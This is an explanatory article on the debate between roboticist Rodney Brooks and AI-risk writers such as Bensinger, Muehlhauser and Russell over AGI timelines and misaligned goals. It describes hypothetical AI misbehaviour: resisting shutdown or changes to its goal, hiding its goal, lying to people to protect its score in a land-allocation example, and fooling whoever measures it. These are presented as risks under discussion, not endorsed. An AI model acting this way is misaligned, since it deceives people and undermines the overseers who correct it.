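# Replies to Rodney Brooks from AI-risk and rationalist writers

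## What Brooks argued and who answered him

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded robot companies including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which built the Baxter factory robot. Since 2014 he has argued that the fear of very capable AI rests on bad forecasting. His critics are mostly AI-risk writers, who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent it should start early. They usually complain that Brooks attacked an argument they do not make. He has replied in later essays and in the comments under his own posts.

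In this dispute, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. Brooks adds that it would act autonomously in the world, as an animal does. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates instead of naming one.

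### The 2014 essay

Brooks set out his position in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), first published on the Rethink Robotics website and republished by the robotics site Robohub on 11 November 2014. The press had been running many articles on the dangers of AI, many of them prompted by well-known people who worked in technology but not in AI. Brooks told everyone to relax, as he thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI, meaning AI that wants to harm people, "anytime in the next few hundred years".

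Brooks reasoned that such a machine would have to form an intent to do harm, understand the world directly, understand people deeply enough to outwit them, and have hands or other tools more dexterous than ours. He thought AI had made little progress on any of these, and that the public had mistaken real progress in one narrow area for progress on all of them.

The narrow front was deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Brooks wrote that a deep-learning program could sort pictures into cats and not-cats without grasping that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander, and without wanting anything. His example for intent was his own Roomba, perhaps the most purposeful robot then in use. It circles a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down, but it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle and does not know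 that houses exist. On dexterity, he pointed out that people had been flying winged aircraft for over a century before a group at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Mathematical work on the equations of flight, more than faster computers, made the landing possible. He thought each thing a malevolent AI would need was much harder than landing on a branch, and he put the time required at "most likely, centuries".

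Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would come. Experts and non-experts had made similar predictions, and a great many had put the date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will come, then predicted that, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Sotala was among the first to object to Brooks making a forecast after saying that nobody knows.

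Brooks's essay discusses only machines that intend to hurt people. Most of the replies start from a case he left out, a machine that hurts people in the course of doing something else.

### Bostrom's book and the first replies

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a different concern a few months earlier in his book *Superintelligence*. His argument runs roughly as follows. AI gets steadily better at planning and scientific reasoning, because both are useful and people will pay for them. At some point AI takes over the work of improving AI, and its ability then grows very quickly, which AI-risk writers call an intelligence explosion. Nothing ensures that the resulting system's goals will cover everything people value. If they leave something out, the goals are misaligned, and a system that pursues them can do great harm without any ill will.

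The harm arises through instrumental goals, such as getting resources or avoiding being switched off, which are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computing hardware would help it, so it has a reason to acquire as much as it can and to remove anything that might interfere, including people. Bostrom did not assume that the machine would be conscious.

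Brooks's essay doesn't mention Bostrom or his book *Superintelligence*. A few days later, the online magazine Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who thought the idea of AI as a creature was a kind of religion. Edge's editor named *Superintelligence* as part of the background and invited comments. Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly each sent one.

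The earliest organised answer came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on how to make AGI safe. On 18 November 2014 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. Muehlhauser argued against Pinker, Kelly and the physicist Lee Smolin, and did not name Brooks. The post is still relevant to Brooks because Pinker, like him, supposed that a dangerous machine would have to want to dominate or harm people.

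Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, added a comment to the Edge page later that month. He addressed the contributors as a group and named Brooks once, to dispute his timescale of centuries. Readers of LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI risk, also discussed the 2014 essay. Several commenters agreed with Brooks that AGI was probably far off, but one of them declined to endorse his call to relax, arguing that safety work is more likely to succeed if it starts early.

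The fullest reply by name appeared in January 2015. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, Rob Bensinger answered Brooks together with the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book. Bensinger praised Brooks for clearing away myths about what current AI could do, and then described three confusions that a reader of the public debate might pick up:

- that to worry about AGI is to worry about the narrow, single-purpose AI of the day;
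- that to worry about AGI is to be confident that it is near;
- that to worry about AGI is to worry about malevolence.

Bensinger's post also brought Sotala's objection to a wider audience by quoting the comment in which Sotala told Brooks that the study did not support confidence in either direction.

Bensinger wrote that Brooks and Searle had matched Bostrom to a stock picture of robot panic and looked no further. This criticism fits Searle, who was reviewing Bostrom's book. It fits Brooks less well, because he was answering newspaper articles and celebrities, and some of those did warn of hostile machines. Muehlhauser made a similar allowance for the Edge contributors, saying that some might be responding to arguments they had heard elsewhere. But Brooks also concluded that AI was a tool and not a threat, and to support that conclusion he needed to answer the argument about misaligned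 goals as well.

### The 2017 essay

Brooks (2017), in "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", began from a news report that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to the report, a million American grounds and maintenance jobs would shrink to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were then doing that work. The essay appeared on his site in September, and *MIT Technology Review* ran a version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, on 6 October. Brooks told a reader in the comments that the essay was also prompted by a TED talk on AI by the writer Sam Harris, with whom he had argued beforehand. He had taken notes on six errors in the talk and included two of them in the essay's list.

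The essay sorts predictions about AI into four kinds, which Brooks labels A to D.

Item A is AGI. Brooks believes it is possible in principle and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he thinks it is much further away than most commentators do, and he wonders whether people are clever enough to build it.

Brooks's item B is the Singularity, the idea that an AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself beyond anything we can foresee. It is close to what Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion, combined with what Brooks describes as an endless Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). Brooks compares belief in it to a religion. He adds that no program in 2017 could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course, though some now can.

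C is misaligned values, or misaligned goals. Brooks grants that mild versions exist. For example, someone who has just bought an air ticket keeps seeing advertisements for flights to the same city because the advertiser's program optimises a badly chosen measure. He rejects the catastrophic version, in which a very capable machine turns everything into paperclips, because he thinks a machine able to outmanoeuvre people would have to understand the trouble it was causing them.

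D is AI that comes to dislike people and decides to destroy them. This is the malevolent AI of the 2014 essay, and Brooks calls it "even wronger" than C.

He then lists seven errors and marks each with the predictions he thinks it distorts most.

| Error | What goes wrong | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run | A, B, C, D |
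| 2. Imagining magic | Nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough off, so people credit it with any power | B, C, D |
| 3. Performance versus competence | People see a machine do one task and assume the wider ability that a person doing it would have | A, B, C |
| 4. Suitcase words | Words such as "learn" cover many abilities, and a machine may have a sliver of one | A, B |
| 5. Exponentials | People assume that a burst of progress will go on multiplying at the same rate | A, B (B most of all) |
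| 6. Hollywood scenarios | People imagine superintelligence arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged | C, D |
| 7. Speed of deployment | People used to software updates forget how slowly owners replace physical equipment | B, C, D |

Brooks illustrates the third of these with a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The labelling programs of 2017 could not (today's models can), so a correct label was very weak evidence of what else they could do.

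Brooks uses the iPod to show how exponential growth can stop. The storage that $400 would buy doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007, and on that trend it should have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone of that year had 256. Customers stopped asking for more once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Other exponential trends end at a physical limit, as Moore's law was then doing, and some supposed exponentials were never exponential. Brooks puts AI in the last group. In his account, deep learning was an isolated success that took thirty years, and no law governs when the next one will come.

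The seventh error draws most directly on his working life. Even brand-new factories run on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and changing the flow of information in a factory takes consultants and electricians weeks. One large manufacturer of the equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He thinks an AI that tried to commandeer the world's industry would run into these obstacles.

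Brooks labels five of the seven errors as relevant to misaligned values, but they concern how soon and how suddenly a capable machine might arrive, how powerful it would be and how fast it could spread, not what it would value. Someone could accept all five as advice on forecasting and still think that a misaligned AGI would do great harm once it arrived. Brooks discusses goals themselves only in his short passage on C and in his answers to readers who questioned it.

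That passage also makes the 2017 essay partly a counter-reply. Brooks does not name Bensinger or Sotala in the essay, but he quotes an advocate of the paperclip argument, whom he leaves anonymous "as an act of generosity". He says that at a recent conference in Melbourne the same person had called for mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. The description fits Russell, who had written in his 2014 Edge comment that AI should be "provably aligned with human values".

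### Replies since 2017

Few AI-risk writers have answered the 2017 essay by name. The main exception is Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. By then the two men knew each other's positions well, since both had contributed to Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI, and Brockman had interviewed them at the same event in San Francisco that February. Russell quotes the passage on misaligned values and calls it the most explicit critique of Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His reply takes up two paragraphs of a long article. The longest answers to Brooks date from November 2014 to January 2015 and respond to an earlier essay, which did not discuss misaligned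 goals.

Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, covered the same dispute but had little or no direct exchange with Brooks. An early post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, answered the claim that real experts in the field dismiss the danger, a view Brooks helped to make respectable. In January 2020, the blog's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* singled out Russell's chapter on the sceptics as the best thing in the book. The passages Alexander discussed from that chapter concern Kelly, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and an expert report, not Brooks. An index of Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists two mentions of Brooks, in 2022 and 2023. One is a note that he grades his own predictions and the other borrows a phrase of his, and neither looks like a reply.

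Brooks (2018) published his own predictions, with dates attached, on the first day of that year, and he was still scoring them on 1 January 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, was still using the seven errors in January 2025 to explain why AI forecasts fail. There is little sign that AI-risk writers have engaged with any of this recently, and no reply to Brooks by name from 2025 or 2026 is comparable to Bensinger's or Russell's. In a May 2026 post, a writer on the blog New Savanna asked, *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) The writer had in mind Brooks's early work on robots as much as his forecasts.

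## Does a distant arrival date remove the risk?

Brooks's 2014 call to relax rested on two premises: that AGI is centuries away, and that a danger so distant needs no work now. His figure of centuries was for malevolent AI, but he supported it with a study of predictions about human-level AI in general, and his critics took him to mean AGI. They disputed both premises, but the second mattered more to them because several of them also expected AGI to be a long way off.

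### A late date and an unknown date

The study was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Many of the 95 predictions it covered put human-level AI about two decades away, and Bensinger's MIRI post quotes Bostrom's suggested explanation. Two decades is near enough to get attention and far enough off that the missing breakthroughs could have happened by then. It is also about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

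Brooks also concluded from the study that most predictions so far had been wrong. Sotala objected that if nobody knows the date, human-level AI might come soon or take a long time.

The record of failed predictions is also biased. By 2014 a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed, so every failed prediction had put AGI too early. Nobody could yet check a claim made in 1970 that AGI would take 300 years. The failures are a good reason to discount the next prediction that AGI is twenty years away, but they don't help anyone judge whether it is forty or four hundred years away.

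Brooks also based his late date on a list of abilities that machines lacked, each of which he judged very hard to build. Bensinger responded by comparing AGI to flight. A scientifically literate person in 1850 knew of many failed attempts at heavier-than-air flight and could reasonably have doubted that anyone would manage it within 60 years. The Wright brothers managed it in 53. Bensinger thought it would still have been unreasonable in 1850 to declare flight centuries away, because nobody understood it well enough to tell 50 years from 500. He warned against hindsight and allowed that people thinking about AGI might be in the position of someone in 1750, with a century and a half to wait. By this argument, Brooks can keep a late date as his best guess, but he can't be confident enough in it to tell everyone else to relax.

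Scott Alexander later named a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, not Brooks. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do and that people should press ahead with it. Alexander describes the fallacy as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". In his example, astronomers who saw an alien starship approaching would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Cowen and Brooks both drew comfort from uncertainty, though Cowen was uncertain about what AI would do and Brooks about when it would come.

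Armstrong made the point about dates in a list of myths about AI risk, again without naming Brooks. He wrote that someone who says AI will take countless decades is being "extremely specific about the future". Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher hostile to MIRI's arguments, answered the list item by item. He dismissed this one as a straw man, saying that only a tiny minority made such claims, though Brooks was one of them.

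### Reasons to start early

In his MIRI reply to the Edge contributors, Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Their median answers gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted scientific progress. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both put more weight on later years than the scientists did. Bostrom thought the chance that AGI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than 10%. Brooks was therefore partly agreeing with Muehlhauser and Bostrom when he argued that AGI was further off than enthusiasts believed.

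Muehlhauser wanted to start work on AGI safety early because he thought it would be harder than managing climate change and would take several decades of careful preparation. Only a handful of people were working on it at the time.

Bensinger made the same case with two hypothetical dates. If AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away, people will be able to build dangerous AGI but not safe AGI for 50 years, and it will be little comfort that AGI took 200 years to arrive. He expected a gap like this because safety usually trails capability. He quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said this happens because researchers take little interest in securing a capability until someone has shown that it is possible, and because security costs money without adding anything new to a product.

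Fisher's remark can also support the other side, since it may be hard to secure something before anyone knows what it looks like. One forum reader of the 2014 essay thought safety research was probably mostly premature because AI was still fundamental leaps away from anything that would need it. Another wanted work to start early but accepted that much of it would have to wait until it was clearer which approaches to AGI were promising.

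Bensinger pointed to cryptography as a field where early preparation had worked. Cryptographers were designing new codes to withstand quantum computers long before anyone could build a quantum computer able to break the old ones. A figure in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) supports Bensinger's point. Brooks estimates that, at one measured rate of progress, quantum computers could need another 500 years to break even the smallest commercial keys of RSA, a widely used code, yet cryptographers are already preparing. Unlike safety researchers in 2014, however, cryptographers know what their new codes have to resist, because the mathematician Peter Shor published the method of attack in 1994.

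Russell's asteroid example has a similar limit. He used it in *Human Compatible* against Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the passage, which Slate Star Codex quotes in full, Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant date is reason enough to wait. But the astronomers would know that the asteroid existed and where it was going, and engineers could start testing ways to deflect it. Brooks doubts that anyone knows comparable things about AGI.

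### What a head start is worth

As an invented example, suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 years, and that making it safe takes 50 years of work. If the work starts now, it ends in year 50, and the chance that AGI comes first is 50 in 200, or 25%. If the work starts in 50 years, it ends in year 100, and the chance doubles to 50%, even though the average arrival date is a century away.

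This assumes that a year of work now is worth as much as a year of work later. Suppose each year of work in the first 50 years is worth a fraction *f* of a later year. Those 50 years of work then achieve as much as 50*f* later years would, the work ends in year 100 − 50*f*, and the chance that AGI comes first is (50 − 25*f*)%.

| Value of an early year of work, compared with a later one | Chance that AGI comes first if work starts now | Gain over starting in 50 years |
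|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 25 points |
| Half | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| A tenth | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| Nothing | 50% | None |

If early work is worth a tenth as much, most of the benefit disappears. The reader who called safety research premature could then accept all of Bensinger's points about uncertain dates and still see little reason to hurry.

The gain also depends on how sure people are of a late date. If AGI certainly won't arrive for 150 years, then 50 years of safety work will finish in time whether it starts now or 50 years from now, and Brooks is right to relax. But if someone is only 90% sure of that, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the first 150 years, the chance that AGI arrives before the work is done is about 3% with an immediate start and about 7% with a 50-year delay. The difference is small, but AI-risk writers think the outcome could be human extinction,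 and a few salaries are a low price for reducing the chance of that by three or four percentage points. Brooks therefore needs to be almost certain of a late date, or to show that early work is close to useless.

### Brooks's later dates

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published in May 2019, Brooks recalled a survey of 18 AI experts for a book by Martin Ford, in which the average date for AGI was about 2099. Brooks had said 2200, but now wished he had said 2300, the year he was using in his talks. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he says that his forecasts in such surveys are usually ten or twenty times as long as those of the next most pessimistic expert. That can't be true of Ford's survey. Without Brooks, the average would have been about 2093, so at least one other expert must have given a date about 75 years away or more, while his was about 180 years away.

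In 2019, Brooks used self-driving cars to argue that AGI is a long way off. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, so AGI can't arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was no sceptic, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over "30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably much further.

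A commenter objected that Urmson had also predicted small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. On that reading, Urmson's figure describes how long it takes to replace the cars on the road and is little evidence of when a car will first be able to drive itself. Brooks answered that the early deployments would cover limited areas and that Urmson plainly put full autonomy decades away. The interviews the commenter quoted are consistent with both readings, so the figure is weak evidence for an earliest possible date.

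Driving is a fair minimum if AGI must act in the world as an animal does, which is how Brooks uses the term. But Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that is very good at planning and science, and such a machine might never drive a car.

On the second premise, Brooks wrote that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about the threats it might pose, because people will have had to re-engineer their world long before it appears. In the example's terms, he put the value of early work near zero. This is a better answer to Bensinger than anything in the 2014 essay. But it depends on AGI arriving late, so it doesn't help anyone who is unsure of the date. And if nobody can say anything sensible about the threats, Brooks can't say they will be small.

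In Om Malik's interview *iRobot Founder* (2025), Brooks gave a new reason for expecting AGI to arrive late. He compared AI researchers to Isaac Newton, who spent much of his life trying to turn lead into gold by chemistry. Newton could not have succeeded, because the change has to happen in the atom's nucleus, which nobody then knew existed. Brooks suspects that researchers may be making a similar mistake when they assume that the brain works by computation. He said AGI "could be 300 years away because we're dealing in the wrong kind of ...".

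The word "could" makes this more cautious than the "most likely, centuries" of 2014. It is also close to Bensinger's point about 1750, that people may lack an idea so basic that they can't see they lack it. Neither Newton nor his friends could have worked out how long the wait would be. In the same interview, Brooks said that if someone had described generative AI to him 15 years earlier, he would have said it could not work.

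### How his forecasts have fared

Brooks publishes dated forecasts and scores them in public, which few people on either side have done for as long. In January 2026 he judged that his 2018 predictions had held up well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. He had not foreseen LLMs, but he had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed.

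Most of these predictions concern cars, robots and spaceflight, and none gives a date for AGI. The closest ones are in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, where Brooks lists the predictions that are still open. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050.

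Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if the thing arrives before the date, and it succeeds if the thing never arrives. This form suits the dispute with AI-risk writers, who mainly want to know whether his dates are too late. His scoring is less helpful, because he claims accuracy when something seems to have arrived early but isn't what people had promised, a category he calls "hemming and hawing". For example, he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a big American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco might think this has already happened, but Brooks keeps the prediction open because people in a control room can still direct a car when it can't handle a situation.

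Brooks would have done well to apply some of his restraint in other fields to AGI. In his 2026 scorecard, he says that in 2018 he nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would collapse. He held back because the market made no sense to him and might make no more sense in the future. Sotala had asked him to treat AGI in much the same way.

Brooks (2017) makes a more direct claim about AI's abilities, that no program understood a page of code as well as a student in their first month. He meant this as a sign of how far AI was from improving itself. The remark described AI in 2017 and was not a forecast, but the gap closed within nine years. AI models now often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

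Improving AI takes working code, whether or not the machine understands it, so the argument would still fail if Brooks replied that writing good code is different from understanding it. In his January 2026 scorecard, he accepts that coding assistants have made real progress. When he once asked ChatGPT how to adapt some software for a new Apple chip, it invented functions, but he says the specialised assistants don't cause that kind of trouble. He calls coding a high-impact but narrow field. It is narrow compared with everything a person can do, but it is a large part of AI research.

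### When AI-risk writers came to expect AGI soon

In 2014 Muehlhauser said he did not think AGI likely in the next decade or two. Many AI-risk writers now expect it within years. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues described in detail how AI might take over AI research before the end of the decade. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it no longer expected research on making AI safe to succeed in time, and that it would focus mainly on persuading governments to stop the most advanced AI development.

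The head-start example helps explain MIRI's change of plan. If AGI is equally likely in any of the next 20 years and safety takes 50 years of work, AGI comes first even if the work starts today. The remaining options are to do the work much faster or to delay AGI.

Brooks's attack on early dates didn't apply to Bostrom and Muehlhauser in 2014, because they didn't predict an early arrival, but many of his opponents now do. His fullest answer to them is *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, where he argues that people confuse four speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build in months. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. When a commenter suggested that generative AI was shortening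 these cycles, Brooks told him he was making the "this time is different" mistake.

Brooks may well be right that AI will spread slowly, but an AI that improves AI would need to work well in only a few laboratories. The first of the four speeds matters most for such an AI, and Brooks himself says that LLMs already have some sixty years of research behind them.

Being wrong about the date also matters more now. Russell ended his chapter on the sceptics with a joke by Scott Alexander, which Alexander repeats in his Slate Star Codex review: sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, and neither group wants to panic or ban AI research. If Brooks turned out to be right, a couple of salaries would have been a small loss. A halt to advanced AI would be a far greater loss, so people who ask for one need better evidence that AGI is near than Bensinger needed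 in 2015.

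## Could a machine understand people and still harm them?

In 2014 Brooks took the danger to be malevolent AI, which would have to intend harm and understand people well enough to cause it. In the essay that Robohub republished, he traced the fear to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted to run things and starts killing them. His critics argued instead that a machine could be dangerous without ill will.

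### Malevolence and misaligned goals

In his MIRI post, Bensinger took Brooks to be assuming that an AGI can't be dangerous unless it is cruel or hateful. Searle had argued this explicitly, saying that real malice requires consciousness, which machines lack, so no machine will set out to destroy us. Bensinger thought both men were mistakenly picturing the AI of films, which becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent, develops pride or resentment, and rebels. In Bostrom's version, AI need not become more like a person as it improves, just as a jet need not resemble a bird. It carries out whichever plan it calculates to be best, and in doing so may treat people as resources or competition.

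Muehlhauser had made a similar case against Pinker two months earlier. Pinker asked why a superintelligent robot would want to depose its masters, since being smart is different from wanting something. In his MIRI reply, Muehlhauser agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, but said instrumental goals would give the robot a reason to take over. One such goal is to keep its final goal from being changed. If someone gave a pi-calculating machine a different goal, it would calculate fewer digits, so the change would be a loss by its current goal. He allowed an exception for a machine that strongly trusted the person making the change. If Muehlhauser is right, a machine that discovers people dislike its goal has no reason to drop it and some reason to hide it.

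Russell's version of the argument assumes the least about a machine's psychology. In a set of slides on misconceptions about AI, he responds to the worry about "spontaneous malevolence" by saying that we need to assume only competent decision-making. Brooks had said that a malevolent AI would need hands or other tools more dexterous than ours. Russell thinks a dangerous machine wouldn't need a robot army, because an internet connection is enough to affect humanity, and people do so with words.

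In his November 2014 Edge comment, which Bensinger quotes, Russell described a machine that sets *n* variables to maximise an objective that depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

This happens because the variables usually compete for the same money, land, energy or time. Anything the machine uses on a variable outside its objective is unavailable for the ones inside it, so the best plan cuts that use as far as possible. A harmful by-product such as pollution can go to the other extreme, because the machine lets it rise if it isn't in the objective and cleaning it up costs money. If a variable uses up nothing useful and doesn't get in the way, the machine has no reason to change it, which is why Russell could say "often" but not "always".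 He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration is a very capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including things people need. The goal is deliberately trivial, but a worthy goal can go wrong in the same way. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of a machine told to eliminate cancer, which could succeed at once by vaporising every human being.

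Brooks answered this question in 2017 with "Well, no," arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. He was responding to a passage that described such a machine inventing incredible technologies while its decisions were "still just plain dumb". Brooks replied that it was plain dumb to think technology might evolve this way.

Russell wrote the anonymous passage. It comes from a short essay that Edge published in 2015. The essay includes a story about the physicists Rutherford and Szilárd that Russell had told on Edge in 2014, and it calls for "provably aligned" intelligence, a phrase that Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) attributes to Russell.

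Brooks left out the sentence just before the one he quoted. In it, Russell says that a machine whose goals don't match human values may make decisions that look stupid to an ordinary person, "no matter how accurate its model of the world". Russell had already granted the machine the understanding that Brooks said it must have. By "dumb", Russell meant that the decisions were bad for people, but Brooks took him to mean that the machine had failed to understand something.

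A reader commented under Brooks's essay that the facts about how to maximise a goal need not overlap with the facts about how to keep people alive and happy. Brooks replied that they must overlap, because to take everything away from human society, the machine would have to trick people into giving up things they would not naturally give, and for that it would have to understand what they want and need. The reader conceded the point but answered that there was "still no impetus for the AI to care", and Brooks did not reply.

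In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) named Brooks and gave much the same answer at more length. Brooks, he argued, imagines that the best plan for achieving a goal people set causes problems for them. Those problems must involve things that people value but left out of the goal. The machine may know all about the problems, but in Russell's words they "are none of its concern," so it won't see them as problems.

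Russell calls this behaviour inevitable, but his argument is conditional. He shows that if a machine's goal omits something, and its best plan damages that thing, the machine won't count the damage as a reason to stop. He doesn't show in this passage that anyone will build a powerful machine with such a goal. Brooks's claim was partly about what people would ever build, and that part needs a separate answer.

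### What knowledge changes

A hypothetical machine divides 100 units of land between factories and parks. Each unit of factory land produces output worth 1 to people. People would pay 12√*p* for *p* units of park, so the first few units matter most to them. The machine has exact data on what people would pay, but its objective counts only factory output.

| Factory land | Park land | Machine's score | Value of parks to people | Total value to people |
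|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 84 | 16 | 84 | 48 | 132 |
| 64 | 36 | 64 | 72 | 136 |
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 96 | 132 |

The machine could draw up this table itself. It knows that people would do best with 36 units of park, but it builds none because that gives it the highest possible score, 100. It would choose the same plan if it knew nothing about parks.

The machine's knowledge of people starts to matter if they can resist. If they threaten to shut down 30 units of factories unless they get at least 16 units of park, paving everything would leave the machine with 70 units, and building the parks would leave it with 84, so it builds them. But if it could use 5 units to convince people, falsely, that the parks were coming, it would have 95. To choose the right lie, it would need the understanding of human wants that Brooks says it must have. So if a machine's objective left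 out what people wanted, understanding them well would make it more dangerous.

### Brooks's case at its strongest

Brooks could still have replied, with good reason, that a machine able to fill in the last column of the table could be told to maximise that column. Most of the difficulty of human values lies in working out what people want, and his critics assume that the machine has already done this. Russell himself came close to saying so in his 2015 Edge essay, where one of his reasons for optimism was that learning human values did not seem harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works.

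The objective would not have to be perfect either. If the machine counted parks at half their true value, it would build 9 units of parks, and the total value to people would be 127. Leaving parks out altogether loses people 36 in value, and counting them at half recovers 27 of that. The result depends on the first few parks being the most valuable, and on the objective including parks at all. Russell wrote in the same essay that nobody yet understood how much more dangerous small errors in a machine's values would become as its decision-making improved.

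Builders also have a commercial reason to avoid failures that customers would notice. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. It cooks the family cat because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Within hours the story is in the news everywhere and the whole domestic-robot industry is out of business. Brooks, who sold millions of household robots, could use this story to show why companies would not keep a product that ignored what people wanted. But the market also rewards companies for being first. A few pages later, Russell describes the race to sell the first fully self-driving car, in which he thought impressive demonstrations had come to matter more than careful engineering.

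Russell found something useful in Brooks's objection. He wrote that it seems stupid to us for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect of some other task while ignoring obvious signs of human displeasure. He explained that we react this way because we care about what other people want and know that we don't know all of it. He proposed building both traits into machines. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out unsure what they were and learn about them from what people do. In a 2022 article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that this uncertainty would make machines easier to control and more likely to defer to people.

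In the land example, suppose the machine does aim at total value to people, but thinks there is an even chance that they don't care about parks at all. If it has to act on that guess, it builds 9 units of park and expects a total of 109. If it asks first, it builds either no parks, for a total of 100, or 36 units, for a total of 136, so the expected total is 118. Asking raises the expected total by 9, so the machine will ask as long as the delay reduces the total by less than that. A machine already certain about whether people care about parks gains nothing by asking.

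Brooks and Russell therefore agree on much of what a sensible machine would do. Brooks expects ordinary engineering to produce it, while Russell thinks engineers must give up their usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. But nobody can train a machine directly on the last column of the table. Builders have to use something they can measure, such as test scores or users' ratings, and a machine can raise those either by doing what people want or by fooling whoever does the measuring.

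### Proofs and horses

Russell called for provably aligned AI, but Brooks considered mathematical proof a "vain hope" because large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. He suspected that researchers had found an interesting problem and promoted it as an urgent one.

He was mostly right about the programs, though in 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification says. Their proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it does not cover attacks on the hardware. AI can now write very long computer-checked proofs, so the labour is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. But someone still has to state what the proof should show, and nobody has a precise statement of what people value.

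Russell accepts much of this in *Human Compatible*. He writes that a theorem is only as good as its assumptions, and that if they are false, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". He describes "provably beneficial" as an aspiration rather than a promise. Proof is then a reasonable goal for research, but not much of an answer to someone who asks how the next system will be kept safe.

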